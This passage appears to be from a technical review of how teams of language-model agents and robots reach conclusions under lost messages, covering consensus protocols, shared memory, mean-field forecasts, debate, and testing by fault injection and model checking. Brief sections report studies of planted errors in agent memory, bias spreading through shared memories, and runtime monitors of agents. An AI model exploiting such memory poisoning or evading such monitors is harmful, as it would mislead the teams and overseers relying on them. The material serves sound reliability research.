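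A protocol around the agents can supply the missing rule. Ruan and colleagues' protocol accepts an answer only when enough agents support it for a chosen number of rounds. It tolerates a limited number of agents that crash or get cut off, and it doesn't wait for the slowest. On four mathematical and general-knowledge benchmarks, it was between 1.2 and 20 times faster than existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5 percent of theirs. The protocol also guarantees that later answers are never worse than earlier ones, but the proof assumes that agents who see a better answer can match it. The receivers in Gong and colleagues' experiments sometimes did the reverse. Filtering can reduce this risk. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) largely preserved accuracy among faulty agents by having each agent score the answers it received instead of trusting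 the senders' stated confidence.

### Shared memory as pooled experience

Many teams keep notes from one task to the next, so a note can do harm long after the message that caused it. Omissions from the notes matter as much as errors in them. In the 480 tasks that Imel and colleagues built, five facts supported the best option and three true but misleading facts favoured another. Accuracy followed the balance between the two kinds of fact in the notes, regardless of which rule selected them. If each fact has a 0.7 probability of reaching the notes, the supporting facts outnumber the misleading ones 76 percent of the time, tie with them 17 percent, and are outnumbered 7 percent. In that last case, the notes would mislead even a perfectly rational reader, although every note is true.

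False entries in an agent's memory tend to last. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent that handles text and images, and traced them to its answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80 percent of the distorted entries were still in memory, and 97 percent of the wrong answers in those cases cited the distorted entry. A second source of evidence protects a memory much as a second route protects a message. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when another record or image still supported the right answer.

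An error can also outlive its own deletion. Many agents write general rules for themselves after a task, such as "always sort by price first". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a bad rule can reproduce:

1. The agent follows the rule in a later task.
2. It stores a record of what it did.
3. It reads that record when it writes new rules, and derives the same mistake again.

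Deleting the original rule leaves the records in place, so the mistake can return. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that this can happen without an attacker, because an agent's own past entries can outnumber its new evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested a memory that keeps records of past tasks but discards any rules after one use. They tested three models on household, shopping and science simulations. After ten rounds of learning, agents with this memory succeeded in 59.9 percent of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5 percent for agents that stored only records and 49.0 percent for agents that stored only rules. When the researchers changed the memory to keep its rules, Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household tasks fell from 54.7 to 26.7 percent.

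The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged rules associated with lower success and checked whether new rules were flagged more often when their sources included a flagged rule. The flag rate was higher in most of the six settings, in one case by 55 percentage points. But the comparison did not control for task difficulty, and hard tasks could produce both bad results and bad rules. These experiments also concern one agent's memory. In a shared memory, one agent may follow a bad rule and a different agent may derive it again.

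Liu (2026) found in *Memory Contagion* that a bias can pass from one agent's records to later agents that read the same memory. A preference for long answers spread even when the memory summarised the records perfectly, and it spread when as few as 20 percent of the records were biased. A bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 runs, so a designer can't assume that all errors spread equally easily. *Always-On Agents* cites a study in which harmful content spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones.

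Separate memories may also keep agents from all thinking alike. In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory*, Hao, Long and Zhao (2026) compared teams whose agents each had a private memory with teams that used one central memory, testing five models on mathematics, programming, question answering and household tasks. Private memories improved average accuracy by a relative 8.6 percent over the best central memory. With Qwen3 models, the gain was 2.7 percent in teams with a fixed workflow and 23.1 percent in teams that organised themselves as they went.

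Hao and colleagues' design also sometimes makes agents try new approaches, which could account for part of the gain. Without this feature, the private memories still beat G-Memory, the strongest central system, in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the two systems store different things, so the results don't isolate the effect of keeping memories separate.

None of these experiments combines learning with lost messages. Zhou and colleagues' teams did not learn from one task to the next. Hao and colleagues used agents that did, but injected no communication faults. The nearest test, by Pina and De Silva (described earlier), scrambled messages while agents were still training, but those agents exchanged no text.

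Suppose five agents have all stored the same false rule, and a sixth sends a correction over links that deliver 70 percent of messages. If the five share one central memory, there is a 30 percent chance that the correction gets lost and all of them keep the rule. If they have separate memories and the losses are independent, each agent still has a 30 percent chance of keeping the rule, but the chance that a majority keeps it is only 16 percent. However, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one agent keeps the rule, and it may later teach the rule to the others again.

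## Forecasting the group from measurements of one member

A designer can measure how a language model responds to other agents' messages by telling one agent, for example, that two of its five colleagues have chosen A, asking for its answer many times, and counting how often it picks A. Doing this for many situations gives the agent's response function, which is the measured probability that it gives a certain answer, depending on which of the others' answers it is shown. If the agent has no memory, earlier queries don't affect later ones, so the designer can repeat the question as often as they like.

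Mean-field theory then forecasts the group's behavior from that of one agent. It replaces the particular answers each agent sees with their average, then solves for an average that the agents' own answers would reproduce if every agent responded to it.

### Following a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups that had to choose between two options with nothing to favour either. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' current opinions and chose again. Let m be the share of agents that favour A minus the share that favour B. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing A was close to

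P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it tosses a coin.

If the group's opinion has settled at m*, an agent that responds to it must reproduce it on average, so m* = tanh(βm*). For β below 1, the only solution is m* = 0, an even split. For β = 1.5, there are also solutions at ±0.86, where about 93 percent of agents favour one option. A group that starts with 80 percent for A should drift towards 93 percent if β = 1.5, and towards 50 percent if β = 0.8.

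Complete agreement also requires the last dissenters to switch by chance. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a group reaches complete agreement quickly if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this level, the expected time to agree grows exponentially with group size. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each had a critical size beyond which agreement would take impractically long. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, but a designer can repeat the measurement on a new one.

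The designer can learn from the forecast whether the group will agree, but not what it will agree on. The equation is symmetric in A and B, so a group that starts evenly split is equally likely to end at either.

### Conventions and the size of the group

Real options are rarely so evenly matched, and language models often slightly favour one word over another. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had found earlier that such groups settle on a shared word without being told to, and can favour one word even when individual agents have no preference.

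Flint and colleagues read off four models' probabilities of choosing each word for every possible state of an agent's memory. They could then simulate very large groups without querying the models again. If xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, the mean-field equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j.

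An agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, was a poor predictor of the group's choice. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified the agents' initial preference, sometimes created one where there was none, and sometimes reversed it. For the words "her" and "his", the four models had nearly the same individual tendencies, but groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his". The designer therefore has to measure both an agent's first choice and how it responds after successes and failures.

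Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 percent as the group grew. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effect averages out as the group gets larger. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to settle.

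The apparent conflict with the finding that large groups fail to agree comes from a difference in what the agents see. De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list that gets longer as the group grows, which changes how they respond. In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time regardless of group size, so its response stays the same.

If lost messages cancel a whole meeting in the naming game, neither agent's memory changes, so the game takes longer but the odds of each outcome stay the same. If only one of the two messages arrives, only one agent updates its memory, and the designer would have to add this case to Pₖ(i, j).

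### A cascade among 1,000 agents

Both studies let any agent interact with any other. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, placed 1,000 agents on networks where each saw only its own contacts. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, began by sharing a political post. Every other agent learned how many of its contacts had shared the post and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined decided again whenever another contact shared the post, and no agent could undo a share. This process, called a cascade, ended when a round brought no new sharers.

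There were four posts and three kinds of network. Two kinds had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, agents averaged about six contacts, but most had three to five and a few had more than a hundred.

The forecast has three steps.

1. Measure the response. For each post, one agent answered the same question 200 times for every combination of m sharing contacts out of k. The share of "yes" answers is f(m, k), with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

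2. Allow for repeated exposure. An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

   F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

For example, suppose an agent has three contacts and shares with probability 0.2 after one of them has shared and 0.7 after two have. Then F(2, 3) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76.

3. Find the average that reproduces itself. Let s be the fraction of seeds and q the probability that the agent at the end of a random link shares the post. Then

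   q = s + (1 − s) × Σₖ wₖ Σₘ B(m; k − 1, q) × F(m, k).

Here wₖ is the probability that the agent at the end of a random link has k contacts, and B(m; k − 1, q) is the binomial probability that m of its k − 1 other contacts share. The calculation starts from q = 0 and repeats until q stops changing. A similar sum over all k contacts then gives the final fraction of agents.

Suppose 5 percent of agents are seeds, and every agent has three contacts and responds as in step 2. Then q starts at 5 percent, rises to 7.0 and then 7.8 percent, and settles at 8.5 percent. If agents almost always share the post when all three of their contacts have shared it, about 10.5 percent of agents end up sharing it.

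A cascade may instead grow to cover most of the network. The table gives the forecast for the smallest fraction of seeds at which at least half the agents share.

| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
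| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations, which used a real query for every decision, came close to the forecasts. Their thresholds ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 percent on the denser random network, against a forecast of 5.8 to 21.1, and from 5.6 to 14.7 percent on the uneven one, against a forecast of 4.4 to 13.3. The post about the police spread slightly earlier than forecast, and so did the post about limiting migration, to a lesser extent. Forecasts were less exact near the thresholds, where chance matters more in a network of only 1,000 agents.

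The post about guns spreads easily on the sparse network because an agent usually shares it after seeing just one contact share it. For an agent with three contacts, the probability of doing so was 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts.

### What the measurement has to include

Measuring how agents respond to the fraction of contacts that have shared a post is not enough, because the number of contacts also matters. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

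Baumann and Starnini repeated the forecast with a response that depended only on the fraction, averaged over every number of contacts found in the network. On the uneven network, the predicted cascade size differed from the full forecast by an average of 17 to 38 percent of all agents, depending on the post. Much of this error came from the crude averaging, which gave agents with at least ten contacts 94 percent of the weight although they made up only 11 percent of the network. Weighting by how often a cascade reaches each kind of agent lowered the mean error over all posts and networks from 14.0 to 7.6 percent, but none of the averages they tried eliminated it.

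Giving every agent a response measured in one large group, from an agent with 155 contacts, produced even worse forecasts. Every post was forecast to spread everywhere when the response was applied to the fraction of contacts sharing it, and to hardly spread at all when it was applied to the number. The designer of a robot team or an office team therefore can't use a response from a published experiment unless the agents in that experiment saw about as many colleagues as the team's agents will.

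The simplicity of these agents helps explain why the forecasts closely matched the full simulations. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so f(m, k) describes them completely. The experiment tests whether mean-field theory works on such networks, but hardly tests whether one can measure everything that influences a more realistic agent. An agent that remembers earlier requests or reads its contacts' arguments would need a response function with many more inputs. The results also come from only one model, one prompt and four posts.

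Measurement also took many queries, about two million per post to cover up to 155 contacts. A single simulated cascade on the uneven network needs at most about 6,000, because an agent answers at most once per contact. For one known network, simulating a few hundred cascades therefore takes fewer queries than measurement. Measurement is more efficient when the designer wants to compare many networks or when agents have few contacts. For the random networks, where no agent had more than 18 contacts, about 34,000 queries per post would have been enough.

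### Adding lost messages to the forecast

No messages got lost in these simulations, but the method can include losses. What follows is an illustration and not a finding of the paper. Suppose each sharer notifies each contact once, and each notification arrives with probability d, independently of the others. An agent with m sharing contacts then sees a smaller count j, which follows a binomial distribution, and its response becomes

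F_loss(m, k) = Σⱼ B(j; m, d) × F(j, k).

This is called thinning the count. An agent that receives nothing is never asked, so F(0, k) = 0. When half the messages are lost, the measured response to a single sharing contact falls from 0.82 to 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. With two sharing contacts, the response falls from at least 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.66.

Such a change can decide whether a post spreads. If every agent has three contacts, a new sharer can pass the post on to two more. Without losses, it persuades 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 of them on average, so sharing spreads to at least 81 percent of the network even if only a tiny fraction of agents start as seeds. With half the messages lost, it persuades only 0.82, and the cascade dies out after reaching about eight agents per seed, including the seed. The cascade can keep growing only if the delivery rate is above 1/1.64, or 61 percent. Near that rate,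 the designer can't be sure of the outcome, because an error of a few percentage points in the measured response could reverse the prediction.

Delayed messages don't cause this problem. Baumann and Starnini show that each agent in their model behaves as if it had drawn a hidden threshold at the start and shares once enough of its contacts have shared to meet it. Since nobody can withdraw a share, the final set of sharers doesn't depend on the order in which agents respond. Monotonic conclusions are safe from late messages for the same reason. If senders repeat each notification until it arrives, lost messages only slow the cascade.

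The formula assumes that the agent's prompt still gives its full number of contacts. If the prompt includes only the contacts the agent can currently reach, both numbers change, and the designer has to use the response for that smaller number. Telling agents that the network is unreliable might also change the response, and the designer would then have to measure it again.

### Agents that exchange arguments

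In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) estimated the response function from runs of about 10,000 groups instead of by questioning a single agent. They fitted a formula to the agents' changes of mind. Most groups had 32 agents, which answered a yes-or-no question over eight rounds and sent each other short written reasons. The prompt labelled some senders friendly and others unfriendly. The formula gives an agent's log odds of answering "yes" as a weighted sum of its contacts' latest answers, plus a term for its own leaning on that question.

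On new questions, the formula predicted an agent's next answer with a balanced accuracy of 75 to 86 percent. This measure gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't, so always predicting "no change" scores only 50 percent. When the formula predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions, accuracy fell to between 61 and 77 percent. The method also worked with larger models. In a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, balanced accuracy was 80 to 82 percent for one round and 67 to 70 percent for all eight.

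Forecasts for groups in general were better. El and colleagues sorted groups into five types, according to whether they began and ended with a clear majority and whether that majority changed sides. The predicted share of each type was off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematical questions and 5 for political ones. The formula predicted that individual agents would change their minds more often than they did, but most of these errors cancelled out, much as the chaotic drone fleet had a predictable average load.

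Randomness also limits how well any such formula could predict the outcome here. The researchers ran each group four times with the same agents, question and network, and the runs often ended in different types of outcome. This variation came only from the randomness in how language models generate text. A designer who knows the starting opinions can therefore forecast a distribution of outcomes, but often not the outcome of a particular run. Lost messages would add further variation, which the experiment did not measure.

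### Debates that leave the average belief where it was

Many teams use debate to improve their answers, but Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain conditions, debate doesn't change the group's belief on average.

In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose it has counted A earlier answers, real or imagined, of which a were correct. Its probability of giving the correct answer is then p = a/A. If it now sees n answers and c of them are correct, its new belief is (a + c)/(A + n). The theorem requires that the agents it hears from be right, on average, with the same probability p. The expected value of c is then np, so the expected new belief is

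(Ap + np)/(A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If all agents start with the same belief and see all the answers, their tallies stay identical, so this condition holds in every round.

Individual debates still end differently. Suppose five agents have a tally of three correct answers out of five, so each is right with probability 60 percent. If all five answer correctly, their belief rises to 8/10, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 3/10. The average over all cases is still 60 percent. If the debate continues indefinitely, the final belief has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The agents come to agree on a random number with a known mean, as in repeated averaging over unreliable links.

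The same calculation covers lost messages. An agent's new belief is a weighted average of its old one and the answers it receives, and losses change only the weights. So if all agents start with the same belief, and correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to get through, the expected belief stays the same however many messages get lost.

Debate can also make a majority vote less accurate, because voting benefits from independent errors. In the example, the vote is right 68.3 percent of the time before the debate and 66.7 percent after one round, because the agents are now more likely to be wrong together. Choi and colleagues found a larger drop in experiments with five agents that all saw one another's answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

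| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

They also report that the agents' average individual accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the model doesn't fit the arithmetic results. A single Qwen agent was right 81 percent of the time and a vote without debate was right 99 percent of the time, but a vote after five rounds of debate was right only 67 percent of the time. This suggests that debate pushed agents away from correct answers.

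Belief can also drift toward the correct answer. In El and colleagues' groups, agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one, and wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. *Debate or Vote* and later papers deliberately produce this drift. When agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy after two rounds rose from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, still no better than voting without debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer rises on average if agents share confidence scores that increase with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar effect by training agents to criticise answers well. According to *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the theorem doesn't apply to creative writing, where there is no fixed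 list of answers and quality can improve from draft to draft.

A designer can use the theorem as a baseline and measure the drift on their own kind of question. For example, they can show an agent correct answers from colleagues in some trials and the same number of incorrect answers in others, then compare how often it follows each. If it follows both equally often, more rounds of debate are unlikely to help.

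### Predicting how well a team will do

Even when nobody can list the possible conclusions, a designer may be able to forecast the team's success rate from general features of the task and the team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, working alone or in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. They fitted a regression to predict the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the success rate of a single agent, and measures of how the team communicates.

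The regression explained 37 percent of the variance in success rates on combinations left out of the fit, or 41 percent with a different measure of ability. At 37 percent, its typical error is about four-fifths of the error from always guessing the average. A version that used only ability, tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent, so the measures of communication added almost nothing.

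Choosing the best arrangement was easier than predicting its score. The regression picked the best of the five in 87 percent of held-out cases, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a rule based on ability alone. But the researchers held out combinations, not whole sets of tasks, so the regression was fitted to other results on the same kind of work. The 87 percent therefore doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar task. That matters because the effect of teamwork varied widely between tasks. Compared with one agent, teams did up to 81 percent better on financial analysis and up to 70 percent worse on planning in a video game.

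Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, argue that people still design such teams largely by trial and error. They propose judging each design by its collaboration gain, the team's score divided by the best score one agent could reach with the same resources. Kim and colleagues matched computing budgets, so we can roughly estimate this gain from their results. It is 63.1/34.9 = 1.8 for the best kind of team on financial analysis and 17.0/56.8 = 0.3 for the worst kind on planning.

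Forecasts can be much more exact when the designer knows how the evidence is distributed among the agents. Chu and Shen calculated how much worse an ideal reasoner would do if it saw only the agents' probabilities instead of all their evidence. They measured this by log loss, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For Alice's and Bob's random bits, the calculated difference is log 2, or 0.69. In nine versions of a task with two noisy sensors and two code bits, the calculation was within 0.02 of the actual penalty for a team running on Qwen3.5-27B. The match was worse for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which made mistakes in estimating its own probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

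## Testing by repeated runs, injected faults and model checking

A forecast built from one agent's responses can miss something that matters in the group, so a designer will usually want to run the whole team too. In *Swarm Robotics*, a report for UNIDIR, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) found no general method for explaining how individual robots' rules lead to the group's behaviour. The designer can test the team without such a method by simulating a mission many times and counting the bad conclusions.

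### How many runs are enough

Suppose a team reaches a bad conclusion with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of no bad conclusion in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5 percent for some value of p, and all n runs go well, the designer can reject that value with 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

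For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If 300 runs produce no bad conclusions, the bound is about 1 percent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million such runs. One bad conclusion in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6 percent.

The bound applies to the average rate over the conditions tested. If a team always fails when fog and jamming occur together, and one mission in 1,000 meets both, a test of 300 randomly chosen missions has a 74 percent chance of missing this failure. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that repeating identical conditions does not characterise a system. It estimates that the weather, terrain, threats and teammates an autonomous system may meet could easily form billions to trillions of combinations.

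Fault injection can reduce the number of runs needed to study rare events. Suppose a team may go wrong if it loses three particular reports, each of which gets lost 1 percent of the time. If the losses are independent, all three disappear in one run in a million. The designer can drop all three on purpose in 300 runs. If the team reaches a good conclusion every time, the designer can be about 95 percent confident that this pattern leads to a bad conclusion in at most 1 percent of the runs where it occurs, or one run in 100 million overall. The method covers only the patterns the designer thinks of. The overall figure also depends heavily on independence, because if a single outage can block all three reports, the pattern may occur in one run in 100.

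Tests of this kind should include an agent working alone for comparison. *The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*, van den Oever's Delft master's thesis, compared four teams of simulated agents that fetched coloured blocks in a given order and differed only in how they communicated. With working links, the teams did better than a single agent, but message loss could slow them down so much that they did worse than the single agent.

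### Fixing the observations and varying the losses

The designer cannot learn from a count of failures how much of the variation between runs comes from the observations and how much from the network. To separate the two, they can list the observations in advance, like the tape described earlier, and make a second list with a random number for every link and time step. The network drops a message if the number for its link and time step is below the loss rate at that moment. The designer keeps the truth fixed, draws two lists of each kind, runs all four combinations, and then repeats the process with new lists.

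Suppose that with a certain set of observations, the team decides "north" with probability q. Two runs with those observations but different losses disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of the verdict. So half the rate of disagreement between such runs estimates the variance that the network can cause. For the scout and the ground robot with a delivery rate of 0.7, the designer would find:

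| What two runs have in common | How often they disagree | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the truth | 30.8% | 100% |
| The observations | 17.6% | 57% (network) |
| The losses | 27.0% | 88% (observations) |

These are the same total effects the formulas gave earlier, but the designer only needs to compare verdicts to estimate them, so the method also works for teams too complicated for formulas. With 1,000 independent pairs of each kind, the estimate of 57 percent would typically be off by about 5 points.

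Agents that choose where to look need a longer list, with a reading for every place they might visit at each step. Teams of language models also need runs with both lists unchanged, to measure the randomness of their text generation.

### Calculating over every possible run

Probabilistic model checking replaces sampling with an exact calculation. The designer lists the system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to every other. If these probabilities depend only on the current state, the model is a Markov chain. A program such as PRISM or Storm then calculates the probability of an outcome over all possible runs.

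In an example with three robots, one has sighted the target. In each round, every robot that knows of the sighting reports it to every robot that does not, and each message arrives with probability 0.7. The state is the number of robots that know.

| Robots that know now | 1 in the next round | 2 in the next round | 3 in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 9% | 91% |
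| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The designer might ask for the probability that all three know within three rounds. In PCTL, a logic for such questions, this is P=?(♦≤3 all know), where ♦≤3 means "within three steps". Following the table from the first row gives 49 percent after one round, 91.6 percent after two and 98.9 percent after three.

A designer can also leave some choices open, which turns the model into a Markov decision process. The program then finds the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of making those choices. Suppose a jammer can block one message of its choice in every round. In each round before all three robots know, they send two messages, so one remains, and it arrives with probability 0.7. The robots need two such arrivals in three rounds, so the lowest probability of success against this jammer is 78.4 percent. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2008), in *Analysis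 of a Gossip Protocol in PRISM*, similarly calculated the best and worst performance of a gossip protocol under any scheduling.

The number of states limits model checking. Gossip protocols often spread the addresses of other nodes. In the example on PRISM's website, four nodes each store the addresses of two of the other three. Each node has 3 possible address lists, so there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Ten nodes with three addresses each have 84¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, not counting messages in transit. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) put the largest models that PRISM could analyse at about 10¹⁰ states. In Farr and colleagues' search, the positions of the four robots alone have 2,500⁴, or about 4 × 10¹³, combinations. Learning adds more states, because a model has to distinguish agents that have learned different things.

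### How far the method reaches with robot swarms

Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, modelled small flying robots that search for a person up to 500 metres from their base. A robot that reaches an empty position stays there as a relay and stores a "pheromone" level, which rises as other robots pass and falls over time. Later robots choose their direction with probabilities that depend on these levels.

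To keep the model small, the researchers let each step stand for 10 seconds, launched exactly one robot per step, and rounded pheromone to a few whole-number levels. Even so, the exact calculation worked only for swarms of five, six and seven robots, because larger swarms had too many states for a computer with 196 gigabytes of memory. For five robots, the probability of reaching a position within 30 minutes ranged from 98 percent down to 4 percent, depending on the position, a difference that an average success rate would not show. The model did not include lost messages. Adding them would require more states if robots could act on outdated pheromone levels.

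When robots are identical, a model can record how many are in each state instead of which ones. Konur and colleagues did this for food-gathering robots, each of which is searching, grabbing, depositing, returning home or resting. For 100 robots, there are 5¹⁰⁰ ways to assign these activities to individual robots, but only 4.6 million possible sets of counts. Using counts let them analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots. However, they also replaced each robot's random moves with equations for the numbers moving between activities, so the model no longer shows how much chance alone could change the result. Counting would also stop working if the robots learned different things, since they would no longer be interchangeable.

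Model checking can include injected faults. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020) give each possible fault a probability that depends on what a robot is doing, then check whether the swarm still reaches its goal after a fault. Checking this for swarms of every size is undecidable in general, but their procedure can settle some cases.

### Sampling when there are too many states

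Statistical model checking still starts from a precisely stated question but estimates the answer from random runs. The number of runs depends on the accuracy the designer wants, not on the number of states. Gainer and colleagues used 4,000 samples for swarms of 10 and 20 robots, enough to keep the standard error of any probability below 0.8 percentage points. However, the answer is no longer exact, and very rare outcomes again require millions of runs.

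Language models make each run take far longer. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, simulated about 320 agents on a grid, each of which moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. In one version, a language model sorted one agent's neighbours. Both versions needed 20 simulations to reach the chosen accuracy, which took about 2 seconds in total without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it. At that speed, the 300 runs for a 1 percent bound would take 37 hours, and the three million for a bound of one in a million would take 42 years. The runs could be split among many computers, but each additional agent that used a language model would add more computation.

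The two versions behaved alike, which is unsurprising because the language model was supposed to reproduce the ordinary rule and one agent in 320 can directly change the share of satisfied agents by only 0.3 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows the resources such tests require but reveals little about groups of language models. The two smallest models failed preliminary checks of the sorting task, so the researchers did not use them in the full simulation.

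Exact checking is possible for some simple language-model agents. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) turns a model's choices in a known environment into a Markov chain and checks it with the model checker Storm. The agent's choice must depend only on the current state. For a team, response functions like those in the previous section could supply the chain's transition probabilities. If 50 identical agents without memory switch between two opinions one at a time, and only the current totals affect them, a chain with 51 states describes the group.

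Agents that remember earlier exchanges are harder to model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study in its sample that applied PRISM-style checking to the plans of language-model agents. It describes two related systems. ProbGuard uses a Markov chain with statistical error bounds, and AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process from an agent's behaviour and checks that model while the agent runs. The accuracy of both systems' results is limited by how well the model represents the agent.

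### Why test results may not carry over

All of these methods need a description of how messages fail. In *A Modeling Framework for Gossip-based Information Spread*, Bakhshi, Gavidia and colleagues (2011) point out that earlier analyses of gossip protocols assumed perfect channels, and show that message losses combined with certain network layouts change the protocols' expected behaviour. But a model that includes losses can still be wrong about when they happen.

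If a link loses 30 percent of messages independently, five consecutive copies of a report are all lost only 0.24 percent of the time. Real losses often come in bursts, for example while a robot is behind a ridge. If each loss is followed by another 90 percent of the time, all five copies are lost in 0.3 × 0.9⁴ = 20 percent of cases. The average loss rate is still 30 percent, so a designer who measures only that rate could underestimate the risk by a factor of 80. Designers need recordings that show the order of real losses on all links at once, because the same ridge can block several robots. The recordings may also suggest a remedy, such as sending the copies further apart in time.

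Unlike random losses, a jammer can wait to block the message that matters most. A million runs with random losses would put the three robots' chance of sharing the sighting at about 98.9 percent, but the jammer in the earlier example can reduce it to 78.4 percent. A designer can calculate this worst case only after deciding what the jammer can see and how many messages it can block. If it could block two messages per round instead of one, the sighting would never spread.

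Agents that keep learning also change after the test, so the Department of Defense's guidebook calls their test results "only a snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change that testers might barely notice. A system may also forget how to handle important situations because it seldom meets them.

A designer can avoid this by switching learning off before the test and leaving it off. If learning stays on, they can treat a whole history of learning as one run. They might start 300 fresh copies of the team, take each through 50 simulated missions with lost messages, and count the copies that reach a bad conclusion in the last mission. This takes 15,000 missions instead of 300, and the result still holds only if the agents' real experience resembles the simulations. If the agents share a memory, the designer also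 needs to reset it between runs. Otherwise, one mistake could affect many runs that are counted as independent.

### What testing bodies recommend

The Department of Defense holds that no single method provides enough evidence, and recommends combining simulation, formal analysis, live trials and monitoring in use. For systems that keep learning, the methods it lists include continuous testing, adversarial testing, tests after acceptance, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor can override the system. These address the objections better than more identical runs. Adversarial testers can look for the moment when jamming would be most effective, and later tests can catch changes due to learning. But these tests can't prove that no problems remain, and a monitor may not detect that a team has confidently agreed on something false.

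In *Lessons in Learning*, CNAS deals specifically with systems that must work together. It makes four recommendations to the department:

- Put leaders in charge of making sure that systems can work together.
- Develop standards for how systems behave towards one another, as well as for how they exchange data.
- Coordinate testing policy so that testers check whether systems are compatible.
- Use common modelling and simulation tools alongside live tests.

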